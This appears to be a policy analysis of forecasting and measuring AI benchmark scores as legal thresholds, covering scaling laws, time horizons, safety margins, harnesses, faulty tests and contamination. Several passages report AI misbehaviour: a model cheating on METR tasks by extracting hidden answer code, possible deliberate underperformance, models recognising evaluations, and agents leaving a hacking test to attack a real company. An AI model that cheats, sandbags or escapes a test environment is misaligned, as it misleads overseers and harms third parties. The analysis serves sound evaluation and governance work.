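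Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each stage of scoring weakens the correlation between a model's results and its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability of the correct answer correlated with compute at more than 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% after they rescaled the probabilities so that the available answers added up to one. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore it, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

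Averaging over more questions does not cancel out the fluctuations either, because moving probability between two wrong answers matters only if one of them can overtake the correct one. A better forecast would need to predict the probability of each wrong answer on each question. These probabilities tend to rise with that of the correct answer, but they vary by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether anyone could extrapolate them.

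Two of the four tests in Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond, are multiple-choice. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding about multiple-choice tests may not fully apply to models that reason before answering, because these models choose answers somewhat differently from those studied. The finding is still a reason to prefer free-text tests if a legal threshold has to work before a model is trained.

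### Using other companies' models

Training a series of small models costs money, and only the developer can train them with its own methods. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses about 100 public models, including 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains in much the same way.

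They ran a principal component analysis on the models' results in standard tests. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. Within each family, capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, which gives two equations:

capability = θ × log(C) + ν

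score = σ(β × capability + α)

Each model family has its own values of θ and ν, but β and α are the same for all families. Weak models from many families can therefore help predict the score of a strong model from another family. Capability can also have several components, each with its own weight.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. They concentrated on tasks such as multiplying two-digit numbers or unscrambling words, which earlier researchers had called "emergent" because models seemed to master them suddenly at a certain size. With so many models, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. Forecasts from capability were also much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held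 up well when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models. The forecast used GPT-4's own results on ordinary tests, so it could not have been made before GPT-4 was trained. Ordinary tests can predict the result of an agent test that costs much more to run, which would be useful once pre-training has produced a working model. A forecast made before training also needs the first equation, which relates training compute to capability, with values of θ and ν for the model family. A developer repeating a familiar method can estimate these values from its smaller models, but nobody yet has the data to estimate them for a newcomer or a company with a new training method.

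### How close the small models must be

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how small models can be and still help forecast a larger model's score on problems with free-text answers. They used the Pythia family, which has eight sizes with many saved snapshots, to predict how the model trained with the most compute would do on school mathematics problems, and removed the larger models from the data step by step. The forecasts stayed useful as long as the data included a model trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted values became unreliable.

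With data inside that range, the forecast of the negative logarithm of the pass rate was off by about 10%. For a model that solves half the problems, the forecast would be between 47% and 54%. With 10,000 attempts allowed per problem, the largest model in the data had to be at least about a thirtieth as large as the target model. Repeated attempts matter for hacking because an attacker can often try again and needs to succeed only once.

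Under this rule, a company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would need a comparable model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the planned compute. That would cost about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, which is too little to excuse failing to produce a forecast. But the target model in this experiment used only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the rule may not hold for runs thousands of times larger. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a wider gap in compute, which suggests that the gap a forecast can cover depends on the models and the task.

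### Tasks without a trend

Even results from similar models don't help forecast a score if the task has no steady trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, results got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

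Small choices in the set-up could also change the results. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text or on computer code. CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues conclude that each investigator has to verify a scaling law in their own setting. A provider that wants a low forecast could therefore try several reasonable set-ups and submit the one that gives the lowest. The regulator could prevent that by fixing the set-up beforehand.

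The 39% figure comes from fairly simple fits to one collection of older tasks, and researchers have since improved the methods. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 465 models and 30 benchmarks, shows that part of the irregularity comes from scores fluctuating between snapshots of the same model. Averaging scores over several snapshots made forecasts of large models more accurate.

Scores on very hard problems are more difficult to forecast, and OpenAI avoided this difficulty by dropping its 15 hardest problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gave small models varying amounts of outside help, which in effect turned one difficult benchmark into a series of easier ones. It fitted a single law to the amount of help and the amount of compute, then used that law to predict a larger model's score with no help. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling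 law. This is probably the most promising of the new methods for forecasting dangerous abilities, because it works even when every small model scores zero without help. But half the errors were larger than 4.3 points, and the forecasts covered public benchmarks, so the method still needs to be tested on hacking or biology.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a small neural network that learns from how other models' scores developed. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The network uses the early part of a model's own training record, so it cannot make a forecast before the run begins. However, a developer could use it during the run to forecast whether the model will reach a threshold, while there is still time to tighten security.

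### What post-training can add

Most of these studies predict the scores of base models, but developers release models after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer can attain after post-training, given the amount of pre-training compute. It uses about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones to estimate a boundary that 98% of models at that compute stay below, rather than their average score. This suits a regulator, who needs to know how capable skilled developers might make a model.

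At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary was 54% on MATH-level-5, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues tested the boundaries by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary was fairly stable on those benchmarks, but up to twice as many models as intended could still have exceeded it. On mathematics the boundary kept rising, because developers found better ways to train models to reason. A threshold based on the mathematics scores that 10^24 FLOP could achieve in 2024 would soon have underestimated what that amount of compute could achieve.

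Zhang and colleagues also checked their forecasts only forward in time, comparing new models with older ones of similar compute, and deliberately avoided extrapolating to larger amounts. Their results are therefore better evidence about the next mid-sized public model than about a training run that uses a record amount of compute. Accounting for compute improved the forecast less than one might expect. The average error in the share of models below the boundary was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

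### Forecasting agents

Agent tests add another source of error, because the result depends on the tools and software around the model. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), researchers trained 849 models on artificial tasks that required using software tools, and predicted the results of the largest runs from the smaller ones. A scaling law based only on the quantity of training data was off by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the makeup of the data, such as the number of different apps and the complexity of their contents, reduced the error to about 3 points. The researchers could extrapolate to compute budgets up to 16 times larger. A regulator who wanted this accuracy would need to know what a company planned to train its agents on, which is much more sensitive than a compute total.

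Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict how well the best agents would perform using only public information. Hobbhahn, who later co-wrote the proposal for the EU's benchmark formula, helped supervise the work. The paper compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the results of newer ones. Three methods started from training compute and three from release date. Some predicted the score directly, while others first estimated general capability, measured by either a principal component or Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers.

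| Intermediate step | Typical error starting from compute | Typical error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| First principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The errors are root-mean-square, for the best models of their time. Release date gave more accurate forecasts in both two-step methods, probably because it reflects progress in algorithms as well as growth in compute. But it is useful only for predicting when the industry will reach a certain level. It gives the same forecast for any two models due in the same month, so it cannot help a regulator decide which of them needs stronger security.

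In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected 54% for models in a simple harness and 87% for models in the best available one. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they expected 55% and 66%, respectively. The gap on SWE-bench Verified comes from elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 33% in their simple harness and 62% in the best public one. A forecast is therefore of little use unless it specifies the harness.

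The forecasts of when agents would reach fixed scores had very wide ranges. With strong elicitation, the estimated date for reaching 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The estimate for matching human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, was also December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years is too wide to use for deciding when a company must secure its weights.

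Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that there are few leading models, that some of their tests looked only two months ahead, and that their method did not account for models that use more computation when answering. They expected this last omission to make the forecasts too low. Forecasters also have to predict the quality of the benchmark, not just the ability of the model. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect agent would score 100% on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found that at least 82 of its 500 problems had tests that reject correct solutions. If so, an agent could reach 87% only by passing some of the faulty tests.

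### From scores to harm

A regulator who had a perfect forecast of every benchmark score would still not know how dangerous the model was. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating this with a regression. Researchers would take older models for which they had measured uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. They would then find the weights that best relate uplift to public benchmark scores:

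uplift = β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

The formula would make it possible to estimate the uplift from a new model without repeating a study that can take months. Different harms would need different weights, since a test that gives warning of biological risk may be irrelevant to hacking.

The proposal is sensible but lacks data. The formula has six weights, one for each test, so researchers need uplift studies of at least six models to get a unique solution, and many more before anyone should trust it. The studies would also have to include strong models, because a linear formula cannot show where help becomes substantial if none of the models studied gives a novice much help. Before a model is trained, its test scores are only forecasts, and their errors carry over into the estimate of uplift.

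Extra computation and better tools can also add to a model's abilities after training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls for forecasts of the gap between a base model and its enhanced versions. For a company that publishes its model's weights, this gap matters more than the score at release, because other people will decide which tools to add.

### Extrapolating over time

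When nobody has details of a planned model, the simplest forecast extrapolates the industry's recent progress. METR's time horizon is a popular measure for this because its unit is intuitive. METR tests models on mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-examines METR's public data on 228 tasks and estimates GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes.

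In its January 2026 update, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days since the series began in 2019. The table applies each rate to a hypothetical model with a five-hour horizon.

| Period used | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 86 hours | 9 months |
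| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 34 hours | 13 months |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 18 hours | 19 months |

The forecasts for one year ahead differ by a factor of almost five, although all three come from the same organisation and the same kind of measurement. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, a working week, the choice of starting year would change the date when models are expected to reach it by more than ten months. The shorter period reflects current methods but contains fewer models, while much of the extra data in the longer one comes from models that developers trained very differently. Later in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated a doubling time of about four months, close to the figure in the middle row. The institute's estimate was for a stricter horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time.

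The three forecasts in the table would be difficult to check because they are all above 16 hours, and METR regards measurements above that length as unreliable with its current tasks. METR does not consider its own June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

The curve that converts results into a time horizon is also open to question. METR's usual method assumes that success falls off with task length at the same rate for every model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports fitting alternatives to the same data, one of which predicted success and failure better. The paper still treats the use of human time as the key idea in METR's chart, because it measures capability in a unit that does not depend on other models.

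*Think Fast* (2026) measures how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. This horizon doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days, which corresponds to yearly growth of between 4.6-fold and 1.4-fold. When the researchers included GPT-2 and GPT-3, the estimate depended on the minimum value they chose for a model's horizon. Without those two models, that choice barely affected the estimate. Including very early models can therefore distort a trend, even though it appears to give the trend a longer history.

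### Have forecasters been too cautious?

Human forecasters can use information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as news of a better training method. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested such forecasts by surveying AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its panel expected a best score of 14% on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, but models reached 33%. In 2026, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

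One miss on one benchmark is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Progress on programming contests may have been unusually fast because computers can check the answers automatically, which makes the contests well suited to reinforcement learning. A low forecast for a benchmark also does not show that the same people underestimate real-world harm. But underestimates are the errors that matter most for safety, and Pimpale and colleagues expected their own method to produce them too.

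The more accurate forecasts relied on information that someone forecasting the industry's best score a year ahead would not have. OpenAI predicted the performance of one of its own models from others trained in a similar way, and Ruan and colleagues already had the new models' scores on other tests.

### Working out a safety margin

A regulator can allow for forecast error by starting duties below the threshold. As a made-up example, suppose a law sets the threshold at 160 on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index, forecasts have a standard error of 3 points, and a developer forecasts that its next model will score 158.

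The threshold of 160 is two points above the forecast, or two-thirds of a standard error. If forecast errors are normally distributed, the model has about a 25% chance of crossing it. A rule based only on whether the forecast reached 160 would exclude this model, and would wrongly exclude about one in four models like it.

To miss at most 5% of the models just outside the rule, the regulator has to start duties 1.645 standard errors below the line:

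160 − 1.645 × 3 ≈ 155

A model with a forecast just under 155 then has about a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, and models with lower forecasts have a smaller chance. Epoch AI estimates recent progress at about 15 points a year, slightly more than the rate in Ho and colleagues' paper. At that pace, a five-point margin means duties would reach the leading developers about four months earlier than they would with a perfect forecast.

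The margin grows in proportion to the forecast error. The next table shows how large the margin must be if forecasts are less accurate, or if the regulator will accept only a 1% chance of a miss.

| Standard error | Duties begin at, for a 5% chance of a miss | Months earlier | Duties begin at, for a 1% chance of a miss | Months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 155.1 | 4 | 153.0 | 6 |
| 5 points | 151.8 | 7 | 148.4 | 9 |
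| 8 points | 146.8 | 11 | 141.4 | 15 |

The margin causes false alarms. About nineteen in twenty models with a forecast of exactly 155 will stay below the line, and their developers will have taken on the duties unnecessarily. As with a low compute threshold, this is easier to accept when the duty is to send a notification than when it is to delay a product. With a standard error of 8 points and a 1% limit, the duties would begin more than a year early and cover many models that nobody considers dangerous.

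The calculation also assumes that forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. If they run three points too low on average, a model with a forecast of 155 should reach about 158, and its chance of crossing is back to 25%. The regulator would then need a margin of about eight points. Developers' forecasts could easily be too low, because a low figure can spare the company some duties and because engineers may find better post-training methods after the forecast is made. A regulator can measure this bias only by collecting forecasts before training starts and comparing them with the finished models' scores.

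## How far can a measured score be trusted as a basis for legal duties?

Comparing a forecast with the finished model's score is useful only if the score is right. A safety margin can allow for luck, such as a few questions that happen to suit a model. But the largest errors often come from decisions about how to run a test, how to mark it or what to train the model on, and the company that would owe the duties makes many of these decisions.

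### Test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

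| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, so a legal threshold of 80% would include it only with the second. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the lower-scoring run about $26,000, so greater spending doesn't explain the higher score. Under the Standard harness, changing only the effort setting shifts the score by as much as 45 points, and Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

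OpenAI had already found the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

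Readers can easily miss such differences. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

One remedy is to give every model the same simple harness, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, where models get only a command line. OpenAI recommends the opposite, which is to test each model with the settings its developer uses in its own products. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them, reasoning that they measure different things.

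Hobbhahn and colleagues favour a common harness with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor for the EU's agent tests. Their method only compares models with one another, so it does not need the best possible results. That works if the harness lowers every model's score by about the same amount. If one company trains its models to rely on remembered reasoning and another does not, a harness that deletes this reasoning could rank their models in the wrong order. The common harness is a poor choice for an absolute threshold, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best. A law with such a threshold should specify the harness and settings along with the score, and should count the highest score the company has obtained with any harness.

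### How to score a model that cheats

METR (2026) had a different problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

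The table shows the estimate under each treatment of these attempts and whether it would put the model above or below a 40-hour legal threshold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Against a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

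METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether a model can write the program it was asked for. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work properly. If the law is about hacking, breaking into the test environment is evidence of the ability that worries lawmakers. The scoring rule should therefore depend on which ability the law covers, and companies should have to report the number of attempts and the result under each rule. Even under a fixed rule, scores could still vary with the wording of the instructions, which METR believes influences how often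 a model cheats.

METR still concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Under a law that attaches duties to a single number, such additional evidence would not affect whether the duties apply.

### Faulty questions and faulty marking

Some scores are wrong because the test is flawed. SWE-bench uses problems from real software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and its own repair is then checked with tests written for the original repair. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of the 138 problems that the company's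 o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, a solution to one problem could pass only if it created a function called get_annotation, a name the description didn't give. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

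Two other audits found problems on a similar scale. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes corrections to a mathematics benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and checked. The percentages are easy to misread because the audits used different denominators.

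| Benchmark | Problems in total | How the audit worked | Problems found faulty | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Engineers reviewed 138 hard problems | About 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | AI agents and a researcher reviewed 286 flagged problems | 200 | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | Engineers reviewed the same 286 | 249 | 34.1% |
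| FrontierMath, all tiers | 350 | AI-assisted and human review | 147 | 42% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 only | 50 | The same review | 19 | 38% |

Faults that make problems unsolvable make a threshold harder to reach. If the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a model would have to solve 400 of the 418, or 96%, to reach a threshold of 80%.

Faults can also inflate scores. Some SWE-bench Pro tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair passes. The best pass rate on the public part rose to 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 problems. The engineers marked 249 of the 731 as broken, so even if the best model passed all 482 others, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. A regulator could not tell from the score alone whether the model guessed what the tests required, remembered it from training, or benefited from weak checks.

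Correcting a benchmark can change a model's legal position. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults that Epoch found in two problems in January 2026. Epoch re-marked the existing answers to one problem, retested the stronger models on the other, and adjusted their scores. If such a correction moves a model across the threshold, the law would have to specify whether the company had owed the duties all along. The fairer rule would apply the corrected score only from the date of the correction, unless the company knew about the error and did not disclose it.

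Regulators should pay for an audit of a test before they adopt it. Such audits are getting cheaper because AI models can now do much of the checking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that the human review that followed found a higher share. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for AI models, but The Decoder notes that OpenAI did not name a replacement.

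### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination happens when a model learns test questions or their answers during training. It can happen without dishonesty, because developers collect enormous amounts of public text and code, and the projects behind SWE-bench are public, along with their repairs, release notes and discussions. A developer could remove every copy of the benchmark and still train on a web page where a programmer explained one of the repairs.

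OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI staff had thought almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning identified the version of the software that had introduced that parameter.

To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases. The exercise shows that contamination exists but does not measure how many points it added to each score.

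Test authors can password-protect their files or include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training. Both depend on the developer's cooperation, and neither removes other copies of the material. A hidden test set, whose questions the regulator never publishes, is a stronger defence. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority could use hidden questions to detect a model that has learned the public ones or is deliberately doing badly on them. A much higher score on the public questions than on hidden ones of equal difficulty would suggest contamination, and a much lower one would suggest deliberate failure.

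Developers can gain access to hidden test questions. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the regulator has to send the questions there and needs the company to agree not to keep them. The test's owner may also have shared it with a developer. Most of FrontierMath is private, but OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it.

Keeping a test secret protects against contamination but makes other problems worse. Outsiders can't find errors in questions they can't see, and a company can't check in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. Forecasting is also harder, because the developer needs to run its smaller models on the test to see a trend. The government therefore loses some of the early warning that a score-based trigger is supposed to provide. It could compromise by publishing a practice set of the same difficulty and keeping the official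 questions private.

Some tests have no answers that could leak. Epoch AI has assembled 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody has solved, so a model can't have memorized the proofs. They are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check any proof, although Epoch warns that the translations may contain errors. Few dangerous abilities could be tested this way, because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked but not whether a laboratory protocol would work.

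### Scores that companies want high or low

Companies use benchmark scores to sell their models. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and said the model had reached the top of that benchmark. A company that advertises its score has a reason to train for the test, choose a favourable harness and publish only the good results. If the same score triggers legal duties, the company also has a reason to keep it low, which it could do by training the model to fail particular questions or by testing it badly.

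Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a company could get a low score, deliberate underperformance and bad testing. Their main argument against the first is that a poor score damages the company's reputation because customers will conclude that the model is weak. They would also ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. They argue that detailed test instructions leave little room for bad testing on question-and-answer benchmarks, but acknowledge that there is more room with agents. As a further check, the regulator could replace a company's results if its own tests produced better ones.

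The argument from reputation is the weakest of these. It works when a company has to use the same number for customers and the regulator. The two results for Astra show that a company might not have to, because it could advertise the score from one harness and report the score from another without lying about either. Reputation also gives no protection if the model is for internal use only, or if the test measures something few customers want, such as knowledge of pathogens. A duty to give the regulator every score the company has published or used internally would solve part of this problem.

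Finding test material in a model's training data does not prove that a company broke the ban on training on it, because a public benchmark may get into the data by accident. Deliberate failure should be easier to detect, for example when a model does badly on one benchmark but well on others that test the same skill.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that satisfy a metric while failing the requirement behind it. It surveys 74 papers that measured an additional quality such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them the researchers also tried to improve the metric, but only 48 examined the effect on other metrics. The paper argues that the AI Act assumes every requirement has an accurate metric, and that adjusting a system to meet the metric won't harm it in other ways. The paper is mainly about rules that systems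 must satisfy before sale, but its warning applies equally to thresholds that companies want to stay below.

Independent testing helps if the tester is free to publish. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for its evaluation of Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. A legal trigger would need an evaluator whose findings the company cannot block.

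### Models that recognise a test

A model may also score badly without its developer intending it, if it recognises a test and behaves differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% as training progressed. These figures count only what the model wrote down, and they are not evidence that any model hid an ability, because the tests checked whether the model would act covertly against its instructions.

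METR saw Sol reason about its test environment too. For a legal threshold, this matters mainly because it makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability than a high score is of high ability. A model can deliberately fail a task it knows how to do, but it can't deliberately pass one it doesn't know how to do unless it finds a way to cheat. Making tests resemble ordinary work and comparing the results with records of internal use should reduce the problem, but an evaluator involved only before release can't see those records.

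### Ability gained after the test

The two settings almost tripled Sol's score without any retraining by OpenAI, so measuring training compute would not have revealed the difference. If a regulator had set a threshold of 25% and tested Sol with the original harness, it would have cleared the model, which scored 38% on the same games about a month after METR published its evaluation.

Better tools can have the same effect. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own code. For each game, the model built what it needed, including programs that searched for moves and small reusable libraries. ARC Prize treats the outcome as a result for the model and its tools together. Most users of a model with these abilities will give it at least a command line, so a test without one measures the model in a setup they rarely use.

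Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the weights. For a model with public weights, the relevant score is the one it could reach after a competent attempt to make it better at a narrow subject and stop it from refusing requests. The evaluator should make that attempt before release.

For models that stay on the company's servers, a law can require new tests after specified events, such as a new harness, a new tool or further training. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the standard agent harness to follow industry developments, even if cautiously. A new harness, like a new test, would require retesting the reference model. The regulator could also add a margin for future improvement. The difference for Sol was 25 points, far more than the ten questions on GPQA-diamond that decided the outcome in the earlier example. A margin of that size would extend the law to many weaker models.

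### Does a high score imply a danger?

A benchmark score can be accurate and still be weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A biology exam is a valid test of biology knowledge, but may not be a valid test of the ability to help somebody make a weapon. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the Joint Research Centre and elsewhere of about 100 studies, lists weak construct validity, gaming and misaligned incentives among the systemic flaws of current benchmarks.

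In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applies ideas from psychology to the problem. Psychologists can't observe a personality trait directly, so they infer it from many imperfect questions. Kearns argues that researchers can infer a model's mathematical ability from many imperfect benchmarks in the same way, since the errors of individual tests tend to cancel out. But the errors cancel out only if they are independent. If a model has seen the answers to several public benchmarks, its scores on all of them are too high, and averaging won't help.

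Kearns also finds that the usual statistical methods often measure something other than ability. Model size predicts benchmark results so strongly that the main component these methods extract mostly reflects the number of parameters. The method of Ruan and colleagues, which Hobbhahn and colleagues adapted for their formula, has this problem. If the formula has it too, a threshold based on the total would largely duplicate what a regulator already knows from a model's size. The duplication appears to be incomplete, because in the EU proposal's data the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

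The thesis proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, and these abilities produce its scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the statistical model predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues. The rating guides that Zhou and colleagues wrote for ADeLe help assess a benchmark's validity by showing which abilities its questions require. Neither method links an ability to real-world harm.

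Testing whether a model that scores well on benchmarks also helps people do practical work requires an experiment with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. The main endpoint was completing the core series of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the other group did. The models of that period already did well on written biology tests, but they did not measurably help novices complete the series.

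The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI almost doubled the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. The trial does show that a regulator can't infer from a written test whether a model gives practical help in a laboratory. A regulator could defend using a written biology score as a trigger for further investigation, but would struggle to defend using it to keep a model off the market.

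The gap should be smaller for hacking, because an agent that breaks into a realistic practice network has done most of what it would do to a real one, and no human has to learn a manual skill first. In July, OpenAI's agents left a hacking test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. A high score doesn't guarantee success against real targets, which may have better defences and people watching, but it is much more direct evidence of what an agent could do than a score on a multiple-choice test about viruses.

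General benchmarks are the hardest to connect with a particular danger. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) points out that they were not designed to measure the systemic risks in the EU's rules. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, argues that a highly capable model need not be very risky and that a less capable one may still be dangerous. Vanschoren, who co-wrote the scoring formula, would add safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful behaviour such as helping with a cyber attack or manipulating a user.

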